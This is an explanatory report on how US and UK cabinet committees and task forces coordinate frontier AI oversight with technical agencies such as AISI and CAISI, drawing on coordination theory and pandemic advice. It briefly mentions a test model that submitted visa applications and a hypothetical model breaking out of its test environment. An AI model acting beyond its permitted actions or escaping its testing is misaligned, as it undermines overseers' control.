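# Cabinet-level coordination bodies for frontier AI oversight and their relation to technical agencies

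## Governments, technical agencies and frontier AI

According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a new United States task force on artificial intelligence (AI), adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and began a 120-day effort to work out how the government should handle the technology. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

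A coordination body is a committee, council or task force that aligns the work of several departments and usually has no operational powers of its own. Other parts of government test AI models, prosecute hackers and repair broken networks, and most of them were doing so before anyone set up a coordination body. Its effectiveness therefore depends largely on what the testers tell the politicians and whether the departments carry out what the politicians agreed.

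### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. The United States also has a narrower official category, the "covered frontier model". Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), this is a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set with a classified benchmark. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could be the best in the world at biology and still fall outside the category.

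An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in a piece of software, watch whether it stays within the permissions they gave it, or try to get it to comply with a request it has refused.

Technical agencies are public bodies whose staff measure, test or secure AI systems, whether or not they can compel anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science department. Its directors set out their concerns to Burnham in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that works through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web page *Super intelligence*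 (2017, revised September 2026) lists its work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices, but does not include enforcement.

In that page's title and the task force's name, "super intelligence" means AI in general. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains.

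Cabinet committees are a feature of British-style government. The Cabinet Office's *List of cabinet committees* defines them as groups of ministers who can take collective decisions that bind the whole government, and the Institute for Government's *Cabinet committees* adds that one purpose is to reduce the full cabinet's workload. The decisions are binding because of collective responsibility, the rule that every minister must support what the government has agreed, even if they were not at the meeting. This is a political rule, and prime ministers cannot always enforce it. According to the Institute for Government, eight cabinet ministers voted against the government's own motion to delay Brexit in March 2019, and one of them, Andrea Leadsom, was still in her post weeks later.

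An interagency task force is looser still. A president convenes the heads of several departments and agencies, who each keep the legal powers of their office. No rule requires them to defend a common decision, though all of them have reason to care what the president thinks. Executive Order 14409 includes the usual clause that nothing in it impairs the authority the law grants to a department, an agency or its head.

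The lead agency is the one that must deliver a task while consulting others. Under the order, the Treasury must form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in consultation with the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Treasury is therefore clearly responsible if the clearinghouse is never formed. Responsibility for the classified benchmark is less clear, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA all lead on it and must consult three more offices.

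### Four tasks of oversight

Overseeing a frontier model takes four kinds of work: measuring the model, deciding what the measurements require, enforcing the decision, and responding to incidents.

Measurement means running evaluations and judging how reliable they are. It requires engineers, computing power, access to the model (preferably before release) and experts in the relevant danger who can judge, for example, whether a model's advice about a pathogen is sound.

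A test result alone does not settle what to do about a model. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a typical hospital network one time in five. The developer could delay release, sell only to vetted customers, or release the model quickly so that defenders can use it too. Each choice puts someone at risk, and engineers have no special standing to decide who that should be. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA makes part of this decision by determining which models count as covered. Even if a covered model is found to be unusually dangerous, its developer is only invited to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as a licence requirement.

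Prosecutors can charge those who do not comply, regulators can fine them, and some agencies can issue binding directives. The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise computer-crime cases against people who use AI to break into systems, but this does not make it an offence for a developer to release a capable model with poor safeguards.

Incident response is the most urgent of the four, and incidents do not always fall within one department's remit. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the American task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In Britain, a cyberattack in November 2026 forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause,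 asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He announced the AI committee the same day, but did not assign it any of this work in the announcement.

A single agency could do all four jobs, but it would be costly, and the jobs can interfere with each other. A tester that depends on companies for early access to their models will probably get less of it if the same agency can fine them for what it finds. But if the tester has no way to reach anyone who can act, its reports will go unused.

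### Why no department holds all four

The American division of labour is the easiest to examine, because the June order set much of it down in writing and Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* maps the rest. (Horizon is an organisation that places technical specialists in government.)

In cybersecurity, CISA comes closest to holding the full set of functions. It co-leads the benchmark, runs operational defence for most of the civilian federal government, and can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. But the NSA Director makes the designation, the directives do not extend to military or classified networks, and CISA cannot use them to give orders to AI developers. The FBI leads investigations of intrusions, and the Justice Department decides on charges. Horizon reports that CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff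 within a year.

Responsibility for biological risks is divided among even more bodies. CAISI is mandated to lead evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, including biological ones, but it tests under voluntary agreements with developers. Three of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, yet the June order gave the department no task. NIST also convenes outside organisations to share measurement methods for chemical and biological security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. None of these bodies can stop a model's release, and if an outbreak followed, the response would fall to health officials, who have no role in the order either. Horizon expects that a biological shock would give a different set of offices the leading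 role. This is plausible, but those offices would be learning the subject during the emergency.

The Treasury's interest in frontier AI comes from its long-standing responsibility for the security of the banking sector. Its Secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose capabilities he described as a "step function change". The department now leads the vulnerability clearinghouse, though it was new to AI and there was little public information about which of its offices would do the work. It must consult the NSA and CISA on the clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily. Britain's central bank has a similarly limited role. It flagged risks from frontier models in November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports, but it supervises only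 financial firms.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles consumer protection in the United States and can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that lied to customers about its safeguards would be an obvious target. However, the FTC usually acts after the harm has occurred, and it has much less basis for acting against a dangerous model that is honestly described. It has no part in the classified benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which gives him a say in the group's work but does not change the FTC's statute.

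The defence department, now the Department of War, has money, can handle secrets and contains the NSA, all of which would help it oversee frontier AI, but it is also a large customer for the technology. Its Super Intelligence Office supports the Maven Smart System and a data platform, aiming to create a military that turns to AI first, and the department plans to add new models to GenAI.mil, its hub for generative AI. Officials who want a model for their own operations are not ideal judges of whether it should be on the market. Horizon describes a dispute over the department's role, in which OpenAI and others argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency. OpenAI has its own interest in who examines it, but the objection can be assessed separately from that interest.

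### Coordinating, advising and regulating

A regulator can impose duties on those outside government and punish breaches. An adviser provides findings that the recipient is free to ignore. A coordinator gets departments to act consistently, and any authority it has comes from the powers its members already hold or from the leader who backs it.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how these roles fit together. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. A committee of ministers can agree on this policy, which their colleagues must then support, and AISI can tell ministers how quickly AI-assisted attacks are improving. But Parliament has to pass the bill before a water company is obliged to report attacks, and somebody has to enforce that duty.

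Agencies left out of a coordination plan can also have legal power over frontier AI. The June order and its accompanying national security memorandum gave no task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Horizon reports that within weeks, Commerce used existing export-control law to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model.

American coordination bodies vary in what they coordinate. The Chief AI Officers Council brings together the officials responsible for AI in each agency to improve the government's own practices, according to the CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members*. It has no authority over what developers release. The Super Intelligence Force has a wider brief. It works with departments on risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and other sectors, and sends recommendations to Trump. It sometimes sounds like a regulator,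 as when its leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", as Stan reports. Yet its first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and its charter reportedly leaves open whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government.

Critics have focused on this gap. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. She has a point about durability, since the next president can dissolve a task force convened by this one. In the task force's favour, its members can use the powers they already have, and a company may prefer to cooperate with people who report to the president. The value of these advantages will vary with how much attention the president gives the task force.

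The Justice Department remains responsible for law enforcement, including the decision to charge. It set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, easily confused with the president's task force, by a memorandum of 13 October 2026. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the department's task force as organising its civil and criminal cases that involve AI, preventing conflicts between investigations, and serving as the main contact point for the president's task force. Prosecutors must tell the department's task force about AI-related cases when it asks, but they can skip this step in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

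### A committee without a laboratory

The Super Intelligence Force will not function as an AI research laboratory, as Financial Express notes in *Who is Jay Clayton?*, its profile of the force's chairman, who is the Director of National Intelligence. Its members therefore commissioned an assessment of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The council's members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who both know the industry well and have a great deal of money in it. The council has no laboratory either, so it will have to get measurements from the technical agencies or the developers themselves.

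In November, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. He was relaying AISI's judgement, including its qualification that this remained "highly uncertain". He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A prime minister can learn a lot from such calls, but only AISI could give him an account from people who work for the government and do not sell AI models.

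The agencies' capacity therefore limits what a committee can know. CAISI's renamed successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This comparison somewhat overstates Britain's funding lead, because it excludes the NSA and the Energy Department laboratories, which also test or could test models. Still, a classified agency's findings are harder to share with civilian departments.

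Coordinating bodies also depend on others to carry out their decisions. A committee can agree that laboratories should report break-ins promptly, but someone must build and staff the reporting channel and read the reports. In the United States that job went to Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who is a vice chair of the task force. Being close to the technical staff matters enough that people compete for it. In October 2026 the White House planned to move three senior officials of the Commerce testing centre into its own offices, and an unnamed official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. The move would bring the centre's managers closer to the decisions, but the report described no such plan for the staff who run the tests.

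## What coordination means and how a committee does it

Officials use "coordination" for anything from copying a colleague into an email to running the whole government on one plan. In 1994 Les Metcalfe, a scholar of public management, arranged these activities on a nine-step scale. He wanted to compare how European governments coordinated their ministries before negotiating with one another, but it applies to any subject that several ministries share.

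| Steps | What ministries do | What this could look like for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each ministry decides alone. | An export-control office restricts a model, and the agency testing that model learns of it from the news. |
| 2–3 | Ministries tell each other their plans (2), then ask for comments before deciding (3). | A finance ministry shows cyber agencies its design for a vulnerability clearinghouse and considers their objections. |
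| 4–5 | Ministries avoid contradicting each other in front of outsiders (4), then look for agreement (5). | Two agencies that test models stop making conflicting requests to developers, then design one test together. |
| 6–7 | A central authority settles disputes the ministries cannot (6) and sets limits on what each may do (7). | A prime minister decides which department receives incident reports and bars departments from buying untested models. |
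| 8–9 | The government sets common priorities (8) and follows a single strategy (9). | Ministers put biological risks first and move staff and money from other AI work to match. |

Metcalfe's steps are cumulative, so a government can rely on the higher ones only if it is reasonably good at the lower ones. A government can easily publish a national AI strategy, but if departments do not tell each other what their tests have found, each will end up carrying out its own version of the strategy.

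The American executive order of June 2026 works mostly at step 3, because it assigns lead agencies and duties to consult. The classified cyber benchmark requires step 5, because its three lead agencies must agree on one threshold. The Super Intelligence Force is aiming for a higher step, but the White House's reported coordination problems with the Commerce Department suggest that the lower steps still need work.

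A higher step is not always better, because agreement takes time and ministries can agree on a bad policy. For a routine matter, such as the date of a test, a ministry only needs to tell the others.

### Avoiding harm or looking for the best plan

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf instead distinguished two kinds of coordination by what departments are trying to achieve when they consult each other. In negative coordination, one department designs a proposal and the others check that it does not hurt them. In positive coordination, the departments pool their options and look for the plan that is best for them all together, which also means agreeing on who bears the burden.

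Suppose a science ministry wants AI developers to report serious incidents. Under negative coordination, it circulates a draft, the interior ministry checks that the reports won't compromise police investigations, and the finance ministry checks that it won't have to pay. Under positive coordination, the ministries might design a single channel that serves the police, the cyber defenders and the model testers, and some ministries might have to give up their own reporting schemes.

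Scharpf and his colleague Renate Mayntz had found both kinds in the West German federal bureaucracy in the 1970s. Departments usually designed their proposals to avoid objections, because the cabinet was unwilling to act while departments disagreed. Interdepartmental task forces attempted positive coordination, but their members also had to protect their home departments. Switzerland has a formal procedure in which ministries comment on each other's proposals. SGI's *How effectively do ministry officials/civil servants coordinate policy proposals?*, part of a comparison of governments, classes this procedure as largely negative coordination because it reveals incompatibilities but nobody uses it to search systematically for ways policies could help each other.

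Positive coordination is rarer because it takes more work. Scharpf and Mohr (1994) gave formulas for the amount of work in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*. If N departments must agree on a fair division of costs and benefits, they have to examine N(N−1)/2 bilateral relations, or 28 for eight departments. Under negative coordination, the department with the proposal only has to check whether any of the other N−1 departments would veto it, which takes seven checks for eight departments.

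The number of possible plans to compare grows even faster. If N departments each have S options, there are S to the power of N combinations. Eight departments with three options each have 6,561.

Negative coordination takes little effort, but it can keep departments from reaching a better outcome. In a small example from the same paper, four players, which we can think of as departments, have two options each. Their payoffs start at 20, 69, 46 and 18, for a total of 153. The first department wants a change that would raise its own payoff to 97, but the change would cut the second department's from 69 to 29 and the fourth's from 18 to zero, so both veto it. No other department can gain by changing its own option without harming another. The four therefore stay at 153, although one of the sixteen possible outcomes would give them a total of 286.

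If the first department can compensate the others, the change goes ahead, because its gain of 77 covers their losses of 40 and 18 and leaves it 19 better off. The second department can then make a move that helps everyone and brings the total to 286. Scharpf and Mohr warn that the example is not typical, and real departments can't measure their interests this precisely. But government departments do make similar trades, and one may drop an objection in return for money, staff or a formal role.

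Scharpf and Mohr then ran computer simulations with randomly generated payoffs and found that a mixture worked well. A small leading group coordinated positively, then sought everyone else's consent, with compensation where needed. This got a good part of the way to the best possible result with tolerable effort. If three of eight departments form the leading group, there are three bilateral relations inside it, 27 combinations for it to compare and five outside vetoes to check. When the leading group could ignore the outsiders, the outsiders made countermoves that cancelled part of the gains.

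The simulations assume that departments pursue their own interests without trying to harm rivals, and they cover only situations in which everyone could gain. Scharpf and Mohr suspected that systems with vetoes would be worse at sharing out unavoidable losses, but they had not tested this. They also noted that if circumstances worsen, a department that still benefits from the old policy can block any adjustment. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where a rule that suited every department when it was adopted may be out of date within months.

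Departments sometimes coordinate more than these difficulties would suggest. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, attributed this to the setting in which officials negotiate. Those who bargain inside a hierarchy, or within a network of people they will have to deal with again, can trust each other more than strangers can. A committee with regular members and a boss who wants a result has elements of both settings.

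### A decision in a British cabinet committee

The Better Government Initiative's *Cabinet Government* (2013) explains that British ministers must seek their colleagues' agreement to any significant change of policy, even one that affects only their own department. They must also clear draft bills, White Papers (statements of new policy) and Green Papers (consultations). Once they have clearance, they need not return to colleagues over the details of implementation. If the science department, which contains AISI, wanted to make developers report serious AI incidents within a day, its minister would therefore need colleagues' agreement, but probably would not need it for AISI's choice of tests for a new model.

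The department first writes a paper setting out the decision it wants, the reasons, the cost and the legal position. Its officials show drafts to other interested departments, which here would include the Home Office, the Treasury and the departments that sponsor the affected industries. The committee has a permanent staff, called the secretariat, which prepares its papers, records its decisions and follows up to see that they are carried out. The secretariat checks that the department's paper gives ministers a clear choice.

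Officials from these departments then meet to narrow the disagreements. Under *Questions of Procedure for Ministers*, an older rulebook, departments had to examine any shared question together before it reached the Cabinet, and ministers could refer a conflict upwards only after they had tried every other way to resolve it. So officials might settle the definition of an incident and the form of the report, and leave ministers to decide whether developers should face fines.

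Ministers may then be able to decide without meeting. In a "write-round", the minister sends the proposal to colleagues for approval. Anyone who disagrees writes to the chair of the relevant committee to explain why. According to PoliticsHome's *Whitehall Decision-Making Procedure Could Be Overhauled To Stop Delays*, officials in Keir Starmer's government complained that this could delay a decision by several weeks even when departments had already worked out their differences. Charlotte Pickles, who runs the think tank Re:State, suggested setting a time limit and treating a minister's silence as consent.

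That would speed things up, but a department with few AI specialists may miss the deadline because it has not understood a technical proposal. Steve Baker, a former minister who called write-rounds the "bane of every minister's life", still thought abolishing them would leave ministers "blindsided" on matters within their own brief.

If the correspondence does not settle the matter, the committee meets. In British committees, the ministers argue and the chair sums up what they have agreed, seldom taking a vote. The summing-up becomes the government's decision, and under collective responsibility the minister who lost the argument must support it or resign. A dissatisfied minister can sometimes take the dispute to the full Cabinet, but there is little point when the Prime Minister has chaired the committee, as Andy Burnham will chair the one for AI.

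The secretariat then circulates minutes that record who is to do what. By tradition, the minutes say that the committee "invited" a minister to act, and minute-takers avoid the word "authorised". This reflects the constitutional position that each minister is individually responsible for their department's business and shares responsibility for the government's policy.

A committee's agreement does not change the law. *The Cabinet Manual* (2011), the government's guide to how it works, covers ministers' powers and collective decision-making in separate chapters. If an Act gives a minister the power to fine developers, the committee can agree on how the minister should use it, but the minister must make the decision and defend it if a developer goes to court. If the Act gives the power to an independent regulator, ministers can't tell the regulator whom to fine. If no Act creates a duty to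 report incidents, ministers need a new Act to create one, as with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Outsiders will probably see little of how the AI committee makes decisions. In February 2025 an MP asked whether the write-round process had changed. The Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare replied that governments do not disclose how they take collective decisions, because ministers need a "safe space" to decide (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025). That secrecy is reasonable for an argument between two ministers, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the paper put to ministers included a warning from AISI.

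### The American ladder

In Washington the same proposal would move up through a hierarchy. The best-developed hierarchy of this kind belongs to the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes the NSC process as having several levels at which agencies harmonise policy and resolve disputes. Presidents since 1989 have kept roughly the same levels while changing their names and membership.

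The lowest level is a working group of officials who know the subject. For incident reporting, it might bring together staff from Commerce, the NSA, CISA and the Justice Department, who would draft options and identify what they could not agree on. Those disagreements go to the deputies committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials. Whatever the deputies cannot settle goes to the principals, who are the department heads, and then to the president.

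The principals can recommend a decision but cannot bind each other. Only the president can settle a disagreement among them, and often does so by signing an executive order or a memorandum. According to Freeman and Rossi, these documents typically specify what the agencies must produce and set deadlines, as when Barack Obama ordered several agencies to develop a strategy for capturing and storing carbon. The agencies still have to carry out the order, and a deadline that gets a report finished on time doesn't ensure that the report is good.

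The Office of Legal Counsel, a unit of the Justice Department that advises executive agencies on the law, can also settle disputes about who has the legal authority to act. Its opinion is decisive if the agencies' lawyers cannot agree. The office answers the questions that agencies bring to it, but it does not have the staff or mandate to manage a policy afterwards.

An interagency task force like the Super Intelligence Force brings disputes to senior officials from the start, which saves time if the dispute is political. If the dispute is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, someone still has to do the working group's job, and a busy agency head is not the right person to do it.

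The ladder's main limit is that it does not change the authority Congress has given to particular agencies. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an article on interagency policymaking, cites a finding that the average American law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies. Lawyers disagree about how far a president can dictate a decision that a statute assigns to someone else, although most agency heads know that the president can dismiss them. The task force's chairman has unusual statutory powers as Director of National Intelligence, including some control over budgets and staff, but these apply to the intelligence agencies and not to the FTC.

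### What the tools can compel

A good deal of coordination is informal. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several agencies who had met over lunch for 25 years to exchange information and work on shared problems. But a lunch group has no fixed membership or responsibilities, and outsiders can't easily check what it does. The formal tools fall into four kinds: consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and White House review.

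Consultation has five grades. In the weakest, a law says only that an agency "may consult" others, which requires nothing and allows little that agencies could not already do. In the second, the agency must consult but can usually decide as it likes afterwards. Even then, the advice can work as a veto in practice. For example, federal agencies must consult the wildlife services before taking major actions that could threaten a protected species, and an agency that disregards the advice risks penalties and defeat in court.

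In the third grade, the agency must respond publicly to the advice it receives. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views, and if they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. A stricter version makes the other agency's advice the default. When the federal energy regulator licenses a hydropower dam, it can reject another agency's recommendation only if it finds that following the recommendation would conflict with the law, and it must publish the findings behind that conclusion.

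The strongest form of coordination requires one agency to get another's consent before acting. The Interior Department, for example, needs the EPA's agreement before it can issue rules on the disposal of coal-mining waste. Congress can also assign a decision to two agencies jointly, so that each can block the other, or let one agency set standards that another must follow.

The June order's consultation clause for the vulnerability clearinghouse belongs to the second grade, because it does not require the Treasury to publish the advice it receives or explain why it rejects any of it. A duty to respond publicly, except where the advice is classified, would take little work and would help outsiders see whether anyone had listened to the technical agencies. The three agencies' shared lead on the benchmark is closer to the fifth grade, because each can hold up the others until someone senior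 intervenes.

Coordination written into a statute lasts longer than coordination ordered by a president. But Shah argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2018) that statutory coordination can blur who is accountable for a decision and insulate agencies from the president, unless the president has a role in the process.

Agencies can also divide tasks or set rules for sharing information by signing an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. Courts generally will not enforce these memoranda, although they look like contracts. In 2010 the defence and homeland security departments signed one on cybersecurity that placed senior staff from both departments in a joint unit under the NSA. A similar arrangement could put CAISI's testers alongside the NSA's without new legislation, but it would last only as long as both sides wanted it.

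Electricity transmission lines are a less encouraging case. Developers who wanted to build across federal land needed permission from several agencies, and in 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate them. Nine agencies signed a memorandum in 2006, but applicants kept applying to one agency after another. In 2009, months of negotiation under Obama produced a second memorandum with clear timelines, a single record and new lead agencies. The White House's environmental council took part in those talks, which Freeman and Rossi think may have improved the agreement's chances. They conclude that reluctant agencies may need a central coordinator, since any of them can block an agreement by not cooperating.

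Unlike memoranda, joint rules bind companies, and courts can enforce them. The leading example is the car standards that the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed together in 2009. The EPA regulated greenhouse gases and NHTSA regulated fuel economy, so carmakers faced two sets of federal rules covering much of the same engineering. The agencies formed joint technical teams, shared data and agreed on a single set of reporting requirements, while each kept its own model for estimating costs and benefits.

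Joint rules are uncommon. They made up 139 of the 3,572 rules that federal agencies issued in 2010, or 3.9 per cent. A joint rule on frontier AI would face a more basic difficulty, because agencies can only use powers Congress has already given them. If neither CAISI nor CISA can require a developer to submit a model for testing, a joint rule from the two could not require it either.

White House review is the most centralised of the four. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send significant draft regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the president's budget office. OIRA checks whether the benefits justify the costs and passes the draft to other agencies for comment. It can therefore make an agency answer objections and explain itself before a rule comes out. But the review happens late, when the agency may already have settled on its position.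 Independent agencies such as the FTC were exempt when Freeman and Rossi wrote, but an order Trump signed in February 2025 extended the review to them.

Review applies only to regulations, which the 1993 order defines as general statements that an agency intends to have the force of law. CAISI's voluntary agreements with individual developers don't fit that definition, so an agency could change how it tests the most capable models without sending the office a draft.

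## Political direction and technical judgement

Two committees can follow the same procedures and still take orders from quite different people. Five questions help to find out who steers a body, whether it is a committee of ministers or an institute that tests AI models:

1. Who sets its agenda? If a minister chooses which dangers the testers look for, they will probably learn little about the others.
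2. Who appoints the technical head, and who can dismiss them? A head who could lose the job tomorrow may not need to hear what the minister wants.
3. Who decides what to do about a finding?
4. Who publishes the findings? If only ministers can, the public is more likely to hear about tests that support what ministers have already decided.
5. Who can overrule the decision, and must they do it openly? Overruling experts in private costs a politician very little.

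During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers took their scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Hallett (2025) described how SAGE worked in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the public inquiry she chairs. Requests for advice came mostly from the Cabinet Office, although SAGE's sub-groups also started work of their own. Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the meetings. He and Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, chose the first scientists to invite. Ministers made the decisions and could reject the advice, and the Cabinet Office decided whether to publish the minutes. The scientists therefore had little control over how the government used their advice, although they controlled its content.

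### Three roles for a technical agency

A technical agency can advise, make binding determinations or regulate. AISI advises, and its directors wrote to the Prime Minister with their concerns. Because ministers can ignore its advice, they lose little by letting it speak freely.

When an agency makes a binding determination, it answers a technical question, and a rule that someone else wrote sets the consequence. For example, a vehicle inspector decides that a car fails, and the law then keeps it off the road. The NSA Director's power to designate covered frontier models is similar, though the consequence for the developer is mild.

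Much of the political argument is about how dangerous a model must be before a rule applies. Politicians can set that threshold and leave the agency to judge whether a particular model meets it. Setting the threshold early makes favouritism harder, because politicians don't yet know which companies' models it will cover, but they may also be setting it before anyone understands the danger.

A regulator's independence is harder to defend than an adviser's because a regulator constantly makes value judgements, such as how much testing a small company can afford.

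Problems can arise when an adviser also has other roles. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, advised ministers during the pandemic while also holding policy and operational responsibilities in the health department. He told the inquiry it felt like wearing "two hats". Hallett doubted that his advice to the whole executive could be free of his department's interests, and recommended making the post an independent advisory role without managerial duties.

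### The argument for political control

Advocates of political control argue that decisions about dangerous models involve trade-offs between values, which engineers have no special standing to settle. This is a good reason for politicians to make the final decision, but not for them to control the measurements, since a minister can approve a model that failed a test without changing the test result.

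The next premise is that people who make such trade-offs should answer to voters. Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, argued partly on this basis for presidential direction of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She thought presidential direction would make agencies "more transparent and responsive to the public" (quoted in Kovacs 2021). Voters know who the president is, but hardly any could name the head of a testing centre.

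However, voters choose a president on many issues at once, and few will change their vote over a decision about one AI model. They also can't judge that decision if they don't know what the experts advised. Congress is elected too, and *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, warns that White House control can sideline the implementation of the laws Congress passed.

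Finally, only political leaders can make several departments act together. A testing institute can tell the health department that its networks are vulnerable, but it can't make the finance ministry pay for repairs. Kagan also argued that supervision by the president could "jolt into action" officials suffering from inertia. This premise is probably the strongest of the three for a coordination body, because overcoming inertia is much of such a body's job. But it supports having a leader settle disputes and check on progress, which the leader can do without choosing the tests.

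### The argument for technical autonomy

Defenders of agency autonomy first cite expertise. Legal Planet's post points out that nobody in the White House knows as much about air pollution or endangered species as the agencies' experts do. The same is probably true of AI evaluations, where a small change in how testers prompt a model can alter the result.

Experts on a danger are not necessarily experts on the consequences of the measures used to prevent it. SAGE's remit did not include the economic effects of lockdowns. An expert group can also represent only a narrow part of its own field. Leon Danon, who took part in SAGE's modelling sub-group, told the inquiry that modellers from two London institutions dominated the sub-group, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice.

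Speed is another reason for autonomy. If testers discover that a model can break out of its test environment, they should be able to warn other laboratories without waiting for ministers to meet. But an agency without political pressure may also act slowly. The argument is strongest for emergencies that politicians have defined in advance and authorised the agency to handle.

A technical agency's autonomy can also protect the government from convenient findings. A minister who has promised that AI will bring growth and a defence department that wants to buy a model both have reason to prefer reassuring test results. Without falsifying anything, they can ask a narrower question, hold back the report until after the model's release, or appoint an agency head who shares their optimism.

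Technical experts have interests too. A testing institute may depend on developers for access, its staff may hope to work for them, and its budget may grow when people are frightened. Independence from ministers does not remove these incentives. Publishing the methods and letting outsiders repeat the tests would help with both political bias and the experts' own, except where publication would help attackers.

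Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) argues more modestly that professional staff should remain able to push back against the White House. A government could give politicians the final decision and let technical staff choose their methods, write their own conclusions and object on the record. It is harder to decide who should set the agenda, because ministers need answers to their own questions, but testers need some time and money for dangers no minister has thought of.

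### When delay is worth its cost

Suppose, as a hypothetical case with invented numbers, that delaying a model would cost the economy £1 billion. If the developer releases it now, there is some chance that it will cause £20 billion of harm, which the delay would prevent. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by £20 billion, so delay pays if:

probability × £20 billion > £1 billion

The threshold is therefore 1/20, or 5%. If the probability is 3%, the expected harm is £600 million, and the government should allow the release. At 8%, it is £1.6 billion, and the government should insist on a delay if it has the power to.

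This suggests a neat division of labour in which experts supply the probability and ministers supply the values, including how bad the harm would be. If ministers value the harm at £50 billion because it includes deaths, the threshold falls to 2% without any change in the science.

In practice the division soon breaks down, because the experts can't give a useful probability without assuming a policy. A delay rarely removes the whole risk, and if it only halves the probability of harm, the threshold doubles to 10%. How much the delay helps depends on whether hospitals use the time to repair their networks, which depends partly on what ministers do.

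Tests measure what a model can do under test conditions. To estimate the probability of a disaster from the results, someone has to guess how many attackers will get access, how competent they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. Two careful testers could agree on every result and still give different estimates, one above 5% and one below.

Experts' reporting habits contain value judgements too. Suppose an institute warns ministers only when it thinks the probability of harm is above 10%. The institute might think of this rule as scientific caution, but ministers would not be warned about a model at 7%, so the model could be released even if their own values would have led them to delay it.

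An expected-loss calculation treats a certain loss of £1 billion as equal to a 5% chance of losing £20 billion. Ministers may reasonably pay more than £1 billion to avoid that risk of a catastrophe, especially an irreversible one. If so, they have to tell the experts, who will otherwise not know which possibilities deserve the most work.

### Scientific advice and cabinet decisions in the pandemic

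Britain tried a version of this division during Covid-19. "Science advisers advise and ministers decide," Vallance told the inquiry. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Hallett concluded that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure, but she was more critical of what ministers gave the scientists to work with and how they used the advice.

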